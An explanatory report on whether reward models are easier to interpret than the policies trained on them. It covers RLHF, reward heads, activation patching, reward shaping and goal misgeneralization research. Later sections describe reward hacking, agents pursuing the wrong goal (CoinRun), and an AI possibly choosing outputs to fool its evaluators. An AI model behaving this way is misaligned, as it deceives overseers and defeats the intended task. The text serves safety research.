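# Are reward models easier to interpret than the policies trained on them?

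## What reward models and policies are, and what it means to interpret them

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a number scoring how good the answer is. AI developers use these scores to train a second network, the language model that people talk to. This second network is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside networks like these. Nobody wrote the inner workings of either one by hand, and both can have billions of adjustable numbers. Research time is scarce, so it matters which of the two is easier to explain and whether the easier one is worth explaining.

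### From human choices to a score

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. A program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A model trained only to predict the next token in web text makes an awkward assistant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which such a model might continue with more questions about capitals. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the best-known way to turn such a model into a useful assistant.

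Before this method was used on chatbots, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* to train simulated robots to do things that are hard to specify with a formula, such as a backflip. People can tell which of two attempted backflips is better, so the researchers showed people pairs of clips one or two seconds long, fitted a reward function to their choices, and meanwhile trained the robot's policy to score well on it. The comparisons took about an hour of human time.

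Five years later OpenAI applied the recipe to its language model GPT-3. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) first fine-tuned the model on human-written answers to about 13,000 prompts. Hired labelers then ranked four to nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 preference pairs, each recording which of two answers a person ranked higher. The team fitted a reward model to these pairs. Finally, the fine-tuned model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model's weights to make higher-scoring answers more likely. In this report, "base model" means the language model from which such further training starts, which in this last step is the fine-tuned model. Recipes now have many more stages, as Lambert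 describes, and the score often comes from a program that checks answers or from another language model acting as a judge.

The labelers in this process never assign the reward model's scores. They only choose, and a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, connects their choices to scores:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

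Here r(A) is the reward model's score for answer A. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. A gap of 3 gives 95%, and a gap of zero gives 50%. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. The penalty is 0.31 if P was 73% and 1.31 if it was 27%. This is ordinary logistic regression, as Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, though with a very large network computing its input.

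Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%, because only the difference enters the formula. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that one can add to the scores any quantity that depends only on the prompt, even a different one for each prompt, without changing the predicted choices or the policy that ideal training would produce. So a score of 5 on one prompt and 3 on another is no evidence that the first answer is better. The question "why did this answer score 5?" is also incomplete without a second answer to the same prompt for comparison.

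The human choices that a reward model summarizes are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. When they held out one group of labelers and trained reward models on the others' choices, the models predicted the held-out group's choices 69.6% of the time, close to the rate at which labelers agreed with one another.

### A language model with a different last layer

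Developers make a reward model by taking an existing language model and changing its final step. Current language models of this kind are all transformers, which turn each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and pass it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, an ordinary language model multiplies the final vector by a large matrix to get a score for each token in its vocabulary. A vocabulary can have 50,000 tokens, and many are far larger. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares two model families that share more than 85,000 tokens.

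To make a reward model, developers remove that last matrix and put a single row of weights in its place:

r = w·h + b

The reward head computes the score as w·h + b, where h is the residual stream at the last token of the answer, after the last layer, w is a weight vector of the same length, and b is a constant. We call w the reward direction because moving h along w raises the score, while moving it at right angles to w leaves the score unchanged. The constant b cancels when two scores are compared. The layers below the head stay in place, and training on preference pairs adjusts their weights together with w.

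Nadaf (2026) examined two reward models in *reward-lens*, a software library for studying such models. One has about eight billion parameters in 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide. Its reward head therefore has 4,096 weights and a constant, and the rest of the network is a language model. Swamy and colleagues note that it is standard practice to give the policy and reward model the same architecture, and often the same starting checkpoint. The two can therefore start out identical except for the last layer, with any other differences coming from training.

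A simple output can also come from a complicated rule. *Why reward models are key for alignment*, an early 2024 post on Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, recommended querying reward models directly, since they return a score for any text, and tried this on a sentence as it grew word by word. "I love to" scored 2.17, "I love to walk" scored −0.39, and "I love to walk the dog" scored 2.31. Reward models normally train on finished answers, so odd scores for fragments prove little about ordinary use. Still, it is not at all clear what explains these scores, even though they were easy to get.

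### What ideal training would produce

A policy, in general, is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in each situation. For a chatbot the situation is the prompt x and the action is a whole answer y, so policy(y|x) is the probability of giving answer y to prompt x. If training did nothing except push the score up, the policy would soon drift into kinds of text on which the reward model is inaccurate, or collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. The quantity that training tries to make as large as possible is

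average of r(x,y) − (1/β) · KL(policy, base)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(policy(y|x) / base(y|x)) over answers drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as they part.

This problem has an exact solution. Put both terms under one average and the objective turns into a constant minus 1/β times another KL divergence, this time between the policy and the distribution base(y|x)·exp(β·r(x,y)), rescaled so that its probabilities add up to one. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two distributions coincide. So the best possible policy is

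policy(y|x) ∝ base(y|x) · exp(β · r(x,y))

and β sets how hard the reward pulls. At β = 0 the policy is just the base model. Suppose the base model gives a terse answer 90% of the time and a detailed one 10%, and the detailed answer scores one point higher. With β = 1 the detailed answer rises to 23%, with β = 3 to 69%, and with β = 10 to more than 99.9%. (The notation here follows Christian and colleagues. Rafailov and colleagues and Lambert use β for the weight on the penalty itself, and write exp(r/β); their large β is a small one here.)

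The formula has two factors, one from the reward and one from the base model. If the base model gives an answer zero probability, the policy does too, however high the reward. For moderate β, the base model's tendencies affect all of the policy's outputs. So even in the ideal case, working out the policy requires knowing the base model as well as r. Real training takes a limited number of noisy steps on a limited set of prompts, so it at best approximates the policy given by the formula.

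### Ways of looking inside

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review with authors from many of the field's main groups, defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal such as controlling it. By this definition, a plausible explanation of a network does not count as understanding until someone has used or tested it. Four tools come up often in the debate over reward models.

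Probing means training a small classifier on a network's internal states to test whether they encode some fact, such as whether the text so far is polite. A good result shows that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) stresses this limit in explaining why its experiments go beyond probes.

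Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, which makes a network hard to interpret neuron by neuron. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites an internal state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature has one meaning that a person can label. In a reward model, comparing a feature's direction with w also shows whether the feature raises or lowers the score.

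Attribution splits a model's output into the contributions of its internal parts. For a language model, the output is usually the score of one chosen token, and for a reward model it is r. Attribution takes little compute, but according to the survey *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), methods of this type often pick up correlations rather than causes.

Activation patching directly tests what causes a network's output. Researchers overwrite some of the network's activity during one run with activity saved from a run on a different input, then measure how the output changes (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a teaching tool for beginners, uses the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If copying one internal state from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run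 changes the prediction from Rome to Paris, that state is enough to account for the difference between the two predictions. For a reward model, the two inputs come from a preference pair, and the output is the score.

### Three meanings of "more tractable"

The claim that reward models are easier to interpret than policies can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

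The plainest sense of "easier" is that an explanation takes less work, whether in researchers' hours, computing time or the number of arbitrary decisions. Nadaf argues that reward models are in several respects structurally easier to study, mostly for reasons of this type. A reward model produces one number to explain, while a language model produces a distribution over 50,000 tokens. The direction w comes with the model, and preference pairs provide natural contrasts.

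Another is faithfulness, which means that the explanation describes what the network really does, so changing the parts it identifies has the expected effect on the output. Explanations that are easy to produce can fail this test. Suppose attribution assigns one layer most of the score gap between a courteous answer and a rude one. If a researcher disables that layer, other layers may compensate, and the gap may hardly change. Nadaf warns that a part's contribution to the final sum differs from the effect of removing that part, because the computation leading up to the sum is not linear.

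The last is safety yield, which is how much one learns about whether a system is dangerous for a given amount of work. Sharkey and colleagues say the field's goals include monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition and predicting how models will act in untested situations. A rough sign that a policy behaves differently when it is being tested, even one that took a lot of work to find, could serve those goals far better than an easily obtained and perfectly faithful account of how a reward model penalizes bad spelling. Since the policy is what people deploy, the safety yield of studying a reward model depends on how much of what one finds there also applies to the policy.

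Differences in size can confound all of these comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues used reward models with six billion parameters throughout, even for a policy with 175 billion, because the smaller model saved computing power and the largest ones were unstable in training. Such a reward model may well be easier to study than the larger policy, but so would a policy with six billion parameters. A fair test has to compare networks of similar size that started from the same base model.

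## The case for interpreting the reward model first

Researchers who would start with the reward model usually claim that it is easier to interpret than a policy of similar size, and that it shows what training will push towards before anyone trains a policy on it. Either claim could be true without the other. A reward model might be easy to interpret but reveal little about the finished policy. It might also be as hard to interpret as the policy and still be the better place to look, because there is still time to fix any faults before training the policy.

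### What the reward head makes easier

Nadaf made the most explicit recent case for the first claim in April 2026, giving three structural reasons. Each saves a researcher a particular piece of work.

Suppose a researcher wants to know why a chatbot refused a request. The policy has no single output that represents refusing, so the researcher has to pick one token of the answer to explain, perhaps the "Sorry" at the start, and hope that it captures refusing in general. With a reward model, the researcher can ask why a refusal outscored a helpful answer, and the quantity to explain is the gap between the two scores.

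That number also splits neatly. Each transformer layer has two parts, an attention part that moves information between tokens and a small network, the MLP, that processes each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the residual stream. The final state h is therefore the sum of the vector the network started from (the embedding) and everything the layers added, and because the reward head is linear, the score is a sum too:

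r = w·embedding + Σ over layers (w·attention + w·MLP) + b

Nadaf treats the network's last rescaling step as part of w. A model with 32 layers then has 65 terms and a constant. If one answer scores 2 points higher than another, the 65 differences between their terms add up to exactly 2. Researchers had long done the same arithmetic on language models for the score of one chosen token, so the advantage of a reward model here is that they don't have to choose a token.

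Preference pairs provide ready-made inputs for activation patching. Normally someone has to write the two inputs, as with the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts, but a reward model's training data already contain thousands of pairs. A researcher can copy the activity of one part of the model from the run on the rejected answer into the run on the preferred one. The fall in the preferred answer's score shows how much it depended on that part. Copying in the other direction shows how much that part alone can raise the rejected answer's score. These pairs are rather crude, though, because two real answers usually differ in length, tone and content, while the landmark prompts differ only in the landmark. Patching alone can't show which of these differences a part responds to.

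Then there is the reward direction w. To study honesty in a policy, a researcher first has to find a direction in its internal states that stands for honesty, typically by comparing honest and dishonest text, and a different choice of text gives a somewhat different direction. Nobody has to estimate w, since it is stored in the reward model's weights. It becomes especially useful together with a sparse autoencoder. If each feature has a direction d and an activity f that varies from text to text, then

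r ≈ Σ over features f · (w·d) + constant

Because w·d does not depend on the text, a researcher can sort the whole dictionary of features from most rewarded to most penalized without running the reward model, and see whether, say, a flattery feature is near the top. On a policy, the same calculation gives each feature a separate number for every token in the vocabulary, with no obvious way to rank the features.

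Some reward models have no single direction w. ArmoRM, one of the two that Nadaf examined, scores each answer on 19 objectives and weights them differently depending on the prompt. Nadaf's library averages the 19 directions by default, but using that average is still a choice of direction, which a fixed w was supposed to make unnecessary.

All of these advantages come from the last step of the network or the data that come with it, while the layers underneath are like a policy's. The first claim therefore assumes that an easier question at the last step makes the computation underneath easier to follow, and that the resulting explanations are faithful. Nadaf's own tests give some reason for doubt, because a part's share of the score did not predict the effect of patching it. A direct test would explain the same kind of behaviour in a matched reward model and policy, such as preferring refusals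 in the reward model and refusing in the policy. It would then compare how much work the explanations took and how often changing the parts they named had the expected effect.

### Why judging might be simpler than doing

An older argument applies whatever the network's shape. In 2000, the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell argued that a reward function is the most succinct description of a task, so it is better to learn the reward function from an expert than to learn the expert's individual moves. Swamy and colleagues build on this argument, saying that for many problems the reward function is simpler than the best policy, for instance because a shallower circuit can compute it.

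Russell later helped apply the idea to interpretability. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) illustrates it with a story by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor does not know. The visitor cannot predict any of the turns but can confidently predict that the trip will end at the airport. Michaud and colleagues expect human goals to be too complicated to write down by hand. But they expect that complexity to stay constant or grow slowly, while the complexity of AI agents could grow quickly. If they are right, the advantage of interpreting the reward should increase as agents improve.

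Swamy and colleagues use a maze to explain the difference. A reward model can learn what a good route looks like from some examples in which a route that reaches the goal without passing through a wall is preferred to one that doesn't. To walk the maze, a policy has to learn the best direction at every cell.

Writing an answer is like walking the maze, because a policy picks each token before the rest of the answer exists. The probability of a token should therefore depend on how good all the answers are that could still follow it. If we leave out the base model and set β to 1, the ideal policy gives each possible next token the raw score

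Q = log Σ exp(r(answer))

where the sum runs over every complete answer that continues the text so far with that token. Suppose only four answers are possible. Two begin with "Yes" and have rewards of 2 and 0, and two begin with "No" and have rewards of 1 each. Q is then 2.13 for "Yes" and 1.69 for "No", and the ideal policy opens with "Yes" 61% of the time. A reward model only has to score each finished answer. The policy's very first token depends on all four, and with real answers the number of possible continuations is astronomical.

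This also explains why a reward function and a policy need not be equally complicated, even though Rafailov and colleagues showed that any policy can be rewritten as a reward function. Swamy and colleagues argue that turning r into Q is much harder than turning Q into a policy, because the first means solving a reinforcement-learning problem and the second takes only an exponential and a rescaling. A reward function obtained by rewriting a policy is really a Q, so it is no simpler than the policy.

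Swamy and colleagues wanted to explain why training a policy through a reward model usually works better than fitting it directly to preference pairs, a method called direct preference optimization. This is puzzling because the reward model learns from the same pairs, so it cannot add any information about what people like. They compared the two routes on summarizing posts, using the same pairs, starting model and optimizer. For the reward-model route, they drew 25 summaries per prompt from the policy, ranked them with the reward model, and trained the policy further on the best and the worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, this route won by 10 to 12 percentage points, and the gap stayed about the same when they cut down the preference data.

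A reward model may be easier to learn from limited data than a policy, because judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Two results are consistent with this. When the task was to pick the best of several summaries, a reward model much smaller than the policy did about as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better. A reward model that scored the summary as a whole also predicted held-out preferences more accurately than one that added up a score for each token, as a policy does.

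Swamy and colleagues then looked for tasks on which judging should be no simpler than writing, so that the advantage should disappear. In one, the summaries were only two words long, which leaves almost nothing to plan, and the longer route gained at most about one percentage point. In the other, they replaced the preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure that essentially counts how many words of a summary also appear, in the same order, in a reference summary written by a person. A network that computes ROUGE-L from the prompt and the summary alone has to contain the reference summaries, and a network that contains them could write them out. On this task the reward model brought no improvement. An extra round of direct training still helped slightly, so the policy still had room to improve.

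These two experiments are the best evidence for the succinctness argument, since the explanation predicted in advance where the gap would close. However, they cover one kind of task and fairly small models. They also measure how much data a network needs to learn something, not how easily a person can understand what it has learned. Swamy and colleagues did not look inside either network, but they suggest using mechanistic interpretability to measure how complex the circuits of reward models and policies are.

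Ng and Russell's argument implicitly assumes that there are far fewer possible reward functions than possible policies. Swamy and colleagues concede that, in practice, reward models are usually at least as complex as the policies they train. They answer that large networks tend to learn simple functions when these fit the data, even though the networks could represent complicated ones. This may well be true, but a simple function can be spread over billions of weights in a way that nobody can follow.

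*Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) argues from size instead, noting that a reward model is often just a small network or even a single linear layer on top of the capable model, and that a simple function of that model's internal states seems to work well as a reward. But this counts only the part on top, and explaining a score also requires explaining the internal states that the capable model computes.

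Applied to interpretability, the succinctness argument needs two assumptions. The first is that the reward model has learned the simple function that people's choices follow, rather than a complicated set of rules that happens to match it on the training data. The second is that the weights represent this function simply, in a form that interpretability tools can find.

### Early attempts in small worlds

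The first attempts to interpret learned reward functions used games and toy environments, where researchers know the true reward and can check their interpretations against it. Michaud and colleagues believed theirs was the first work to apply neural-network interpretability to reward functions. One of their environments was an 11-by-11 grid containing an agent and a goal. The goal was in the top left or bottom right corner, with equal probability. The true reward was 1 when the agent covered the goal and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained a network to predict this reward from two images of the grid, taken before and after a move.

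They then made saliency maps, which show how strongly the output responds to a small change in each pixel. The network responded mainly to the second image, even though the true rule finds the goal in the first image and then checks in the second whether the agent covers it. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had learned a simpler rule, which outputs 0 if a goal is visible in the second image and 1 if not. They tested this guess on images they made by hand. The network's output was close to 1 when they deleted the goal, although the agent had not reached a goal. It was close to 0 when there were two goals and the agent stood on one, and strongly negative when there were many goals.

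This example seems to support the first claim. The learned function was simple, and the team identified it and confirmed their finding with a few tests. It was also the wrong function, which is useful to know before training a policy on it.

The same experiment gives less support to the second claim. Michaud and colleagues trained a policy on the network's outputs in a world with a goal in both corners, where those outputs were badly wrong. The policy earned almost as much true reward as one trained on the true reward function. The fault they had found was real, but it made little difference to the policy in that world. It could matter more in another world they describe, where touching a certain object removes all the goals. An agent trained on the faulty reward would head straight for that object.

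Similarly, in the Atari game Seaquest, the learned reward function relied mostly on the score shown on the screen. Removing the score made its output much noisier, but a policy trained on that output still reached 540 points, compared with 712 for one trained with the score visible. Policies trained on the true reward lost proportionally more when the score was hidden, falling from 1,746 points to 934.

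Michaud and colleagues blame the tools, which treat every change in the output as equally important. Multiplying all rewards by ten changes the output enormously but leaves the best policy unchanged, while swapping the rewards of the best and second-best outcomes can change the output only slightly and alter the policy completely. They conclude that interpreting rewards may need quite different methods from interpreting policies.

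Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, took up that suggestion. Many reward functions lead to the same best policy, so one can look for the simplest of them and read that one. The changes they allow go by the name of potential shaping. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and replace the reward r for a move from s to s′ by

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

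where γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Over a whole episode the added terms cancel one another except for the potential of the starting state. The policy cannot change where it starts, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

One of their test cases was a 10 by 10 grid with a reward of 1 at a goal in the corner and 0 everywhere else. They disguised this reward by shaping it with the distance to the goal. For a version with round numbers, let γ be 0.9, let the episode end at the goal, and let the potential be minus the number of steps to the goal. A move from five steps away to four then earns 5 − 0.9 × 4 = 1.4. The second column of the table gives the disguised rewards for some other moves.

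| Move | Disguised reward | Correction | Simplified reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 10 steps away to 9 | 1.9 | −1.9 | 0 |
| From 5 steps away to 4 | 1.4 | −1.4 | 0 |
| From 5 steps away to 6 | −0.4 | +0.4 | 0 |
| From 1 step away to the goal | 2.0 | −1.0 | 1 |

The disguise does not change the best policy, but someone who saw only the disguised rewards would see a different number at almost every distance and might well conclude that the agent is rewarded for moving about far from the goal. An agent that starts two steps away and walks straight to the goal collects a discounted total of 0.9 under the original reward and 2.9 under the disguised one. If it first takes one step in the wrong direction, it collects 0.729 and 2.729, so the disguise adds exactly 2 to both routes.

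Shaping the reward again with the opposite potential removes the disguise. Jenner and Gleave's program is not given that potential, so it searches for one by assigning each square an adjustable number and using gradient descent to minimize the average size of the rewards. This favours reward functions that are zero almost everywhere. An alternative version favours rewards that change little from one move to the next. On the disguised grids, the program recovered something close to the original reward, even when the potentials were random.

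The program did much less well on reward functions that a network had learned. Jenner and Gleave trained some on simulated preference comparisons, using Christiano and colleagues' method. In the grid worlds, these stayed noisy and hard to understand after simplification. Reward functions learned from demonstrations were even further from the true reward. Results were better in a task where a car has to get up a hill, though some noise remained. Because the program had cleaned up disguised versions of the true reward in that task, Jenner and Gleave think the remaining noise reflects real errors in what the networks had learned.

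The method can do little to simplify reward models for language models. A chatbot's starting state is the prompt, so potential shaping can change an answer's total score only by an amount that depends on the prompt. That amount cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt, so shaping cannot simplify the reward model's preferences between them.

### Seeing the objective before training

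When a trained policy behaves badly, its behaviour does not show whether the reward was wrong or the policy failed to learn what the reward favoured. Both Michaud and colleagues and Jenner and Gleave give this as a reason to examine the reward function directly, and Jenner and Gleave add that training a policy to find out can be very expensive. Nadaf calls the reward model the most safety-critical component of the whole process, arguing that if it encodes the wrong preferences, "an optimised policy inherits those preferences exactly ...".

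Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, made a more careful version of this argument in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022). He proposed that AI systems should eventually do most alignment research and that people should concentrate on evaluating it, which he thought was a lot easier than producing it. In the forum discussion of the post, a commenter agreed about evaluating behaviour but not about evaluating motives. The commenter argued that an AI system planning towards its own goals might choose outputs precisely because they fool the evaluator, and that judging its motives would probably require better interpretability than anyone had at the time.

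Leike agreed that motives matter, and replied that an important consideration was whether one pictures them coming from the reward model, "which we can test extensively and hopefully interpret somewhat", or from "some opaque inner optimizers". An inner optimizer is a process that arises inside the policy during training and pursues its own goal, which may differ from what the reward model scores highly. Developers can look for motives that come from the reward model in a separate network, before the policy exists and with as many test inputs as they like. But if the motives come from an inner optimizer, the reward model may look fine while the policy is dangerous.

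Leike's reply is conditional, and he claims little for interpretability itself. He hedges with "hopefully" and "somewhat", and he called himself bullish about evaluating behaviour and evaluating reward models on average and adversarial cases. Neither kind of evaluation requires examining the network's internals.

In December 2022, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda introduced *200 COP in MI*, a series of concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability. One of the problems is to interpret the reward model behind an open RLHF-trained language model. Nanda knew of little work on this and expected "a lot of low hanging fruit". He thought even typing in text and watching the scores would be a good start. He rated the problem C for difficulty and rated interpreting the RLHF-trained model itself D, the hardest grade.

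That compares a reward model directly with its policy and favours the reward model, but it is a guess. Nanda called the grades pretty rough and said his views on reinforcement learning were fairly uninformed because his expertise was in language models. Easy discoveries are also likely wherever few people have looked, and they are weak evidence of how hard later work will be.

The second claim holds only if there is a separate reward model to interpret and the policy ends up favouring roughly what the reward model favours. Nadaf's "exactly" is too strong even for ideal training, because the ideal policy also depends on the base model. Training pushes a policy towards whatever scores highest, which may be text quite unlike the preference pairs, so researchers also need to examine the reward model on such text. If they study only ordinary pairs, they could miss the fault that the policy later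 exploits. The second claim can be tested without settling the first. Researchers would examine a reward model, write down what a policy trained on it will do wrong, train the policy, and count how many predictions come true. This would show that interpretability helped only if the predictions were more accurate than those of someone who had looked only at the scores.

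## The replies that policies diverge and that reward models are just as opaque

Even a complete explanation of a reward model describes only what training pushes the policy towards, and critics of the reward-first approach doubt that the policy ends up there. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda that Leike co-wrote, calls this problem the reward-result gap. It is the difference between the reward model and the reward function that the agent's behaviour suggests it is optimizing. Other critics dispute that reward models are easier to interpret, since a reward model is itself a large language model.

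### The base model still counts

Take a prompt with only two possible answers. The base model gives the first answer 99% of the time and the second 1% of the time. The reward model scores the first answer 1 and the second 3, which by the Bradley-Terry formula means that a person would choose the second 88% of the time. With β = 1, the ideal policy weights each answer by its base probability times the exponential of its score:

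first answer: 0.99 × e^1 = 2.69

second answer: 0.01 × e^3 = 0.20

The first answer's share of the total is 2.69 / 2.89, or 93%. So the policy gives the lower-scored answer 93% of the time, even though training has worked perfectly. Someone who had read only the reward model would probably have predicted that the policy would usually give the higher-scored answer.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the base model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. In the example, the prior odds are 99 to 1 for the first answer. The evidence favours the second by a factor of e^2, about 7.4, so the updated odds are still 13.4 to 1 for the first. The two answers would be equally likely at β = 2.3, and at β = 5 the policy would give the second more than 99% of the time.

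Defenders of the reward-first approach can reply that this is easy to correct for. A researcher can use two answers' scores and base probabilities, all available before training, to predict how the ideal policy will divide its choices between them. But this works only for answers that someone has thought to compare, because the probability of any single answer depends on all the others.

Real training only approximates the ideal policy, and different recipes can lead to different results. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites a comparison by Gao and colleagues of two ways to keep a policy near its base model. One penalizes the distance between them, and the other stops training once the policy has moved a certain distance. At the same distance, policies trained with the penalty scored higher on the reward model but no better on the true measure of quality. Since the scores differed,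 the policies must have differed, so predicting a policy also requires taking the training recipe into account.

The base model can influence the reward model as well as the policy. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper et al., 2023) describes a base model in which sounding confident goes together with being correct. A reward model built from it will learn that confidence is good and reinforce confidence in the policy. Christian and colleagues' results also suggest that reward models inherit some leanings from their base models. Studying the reward model could reveal this influence, but not the influence that enters through the policy's own starting point.

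### Reinforcement does not copy the goal

In the simplest reinforcement-learning methods for language models, each answer y to a prompt x changes the policy's weights by an amount proportional to

(r − average r) × gradient of log policy(y|x)

The gradient is the direction in weight space that makes the answer more likely. The reward model contributes only the number r, which determines how far the weights move and whether the answer becomes more or less likely. The policy receives no information about how the reward model computed r.

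The AI researcher Alex Turner drew a broader conclusion from this in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that reinforcement learning won't generally produce reward optimizers, meaning agents that reliably prefer getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. Suppose a person presses a button to reward an AI whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the reward, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. The AI may later learn what the button does and still not be inclined to press it, because thoughts about the button never led to reward.

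Turner answers the objection that training selects for policies that get high reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a training environment is the only red object, selecting for reward also selects for going to red objects. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing people who mainly care about it. Some learning algorithms provably reach the policy with the highest reward, but he considers these proofs irrelevant because they assume far more exploration than any real agent could survive.

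People disagree about how widely the argument applies. Turner later restricted it to policy-gradient methods that don't use an explicit model of the world, a class that includes the usual algorithms for training chatbots. The writer Gwern disagrees, according to the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, and thinks reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. In 2025 Turner also conceded that he had overlooked the fact that language models are trained on text about rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about reward that it can strengthen.

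This argument weakens the reward-first approach less than its title suggests. If a reward model gives flattery high scores, training strengthens whatever produces flattery, whether or not the policy aims for high scores. Turner himself describes reward as a reinforcement schedule, and knowing the schedule would help predict the result of training. But a researcher can't infer from the reward model why the policy flatters, and therefore whether it will still do so in situations unlike those in training. A policy that did aim for high scores might be easier to predict from the reward model, since in a new situation it would do whatever it expected to score well.

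### Several goals can fit the same rewards

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in video games with very simple rewards. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin, which is worth 10. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the right end.

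They call this goal misgeneralization: the agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what the reward favours. Going to the coin and running right had earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward gave the agent no reason to learn one rather than the other. This is a serious problem for the second claim, that the reward shows where training leads. A reward of 10 points for the coin is as easy to interpret as a reward can be, yet it wrongly suggests that the agent will go to the coin in the new situation.

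The two goals need not match perfectly in training. In another game, the agent collected keys and earned a reward for each chest it opened with them. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so keys were always worth having. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it even spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its on-screen inventory.

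Langosco and colleagues also compared the policy with a critic, a second network that learned from the same rewards to estimate how much reward is still to come. This differs from a reward model, which scores what has already happened. In CoinRun the critic gave high values near the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers changed the end wall so that the agent could pass through it, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. Apparently the critic had learned to value reaching the wall while the policy had learned to move right, so someone with a perfectly faithful explanation of the critic would still have predicted the policy's behaviour wrongly.

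Looking inside a policy can reveal things that a researcher who knew only the reward would probably not expect. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Asking for help improved performance, but when the decision to ask was based on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made mistakes. Further investigation suggested that this internal state did not represent the coin at all.

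Defenders can reply that knowing the reward still rules out most goals. An agent that ran left, or avoided the end of the level, would have earned nothing in training. Someone who knows the reward and the training levels can list the goals that would have earned the full reward, such as reaching the coin, reaching the wall or moving right. They can then build levels in which these goals conflict.

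Training on such levels can also prevent the problem. Goal misgeneralization became much rarer when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the coin experiment and found that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. A maze game required more variation. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner, and it kept relying on location until they let the cheese appear across quite a large region.

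A chatbot's possible goals are much harder to list. If human labelers never notice a certain kind of error, giving correct answers and giving answers that look correct earn the same reward on prompts where that error can occur. The reward model narrows the possibilities but doesn't rule out either of these goals, and the difference between them matters a great deal for safety.

Michaud and colleagues accept that researchers should also interpret policies, to detect failures caused by imperfect optimization. But policies can fail even when little is wrong with the optimization, as the coin agent did after reliably reaching the coin in training.

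### High scores on unfamiliar text

A policy can also surprise people by doing exactly what its reward model favours. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* reproduces an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues with Atari games. The researchers took their best reward model for a game, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. During training, the agent's score from the reward model rose while its actual game score fell sharply.

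Similarly, language models trained without a penalty for diverging from the base model often end up writing nonsense, according to Casper and colleagues. Even correct labels may not prevent this, because many different reward functions fit the same human choices but disagree about other cases.

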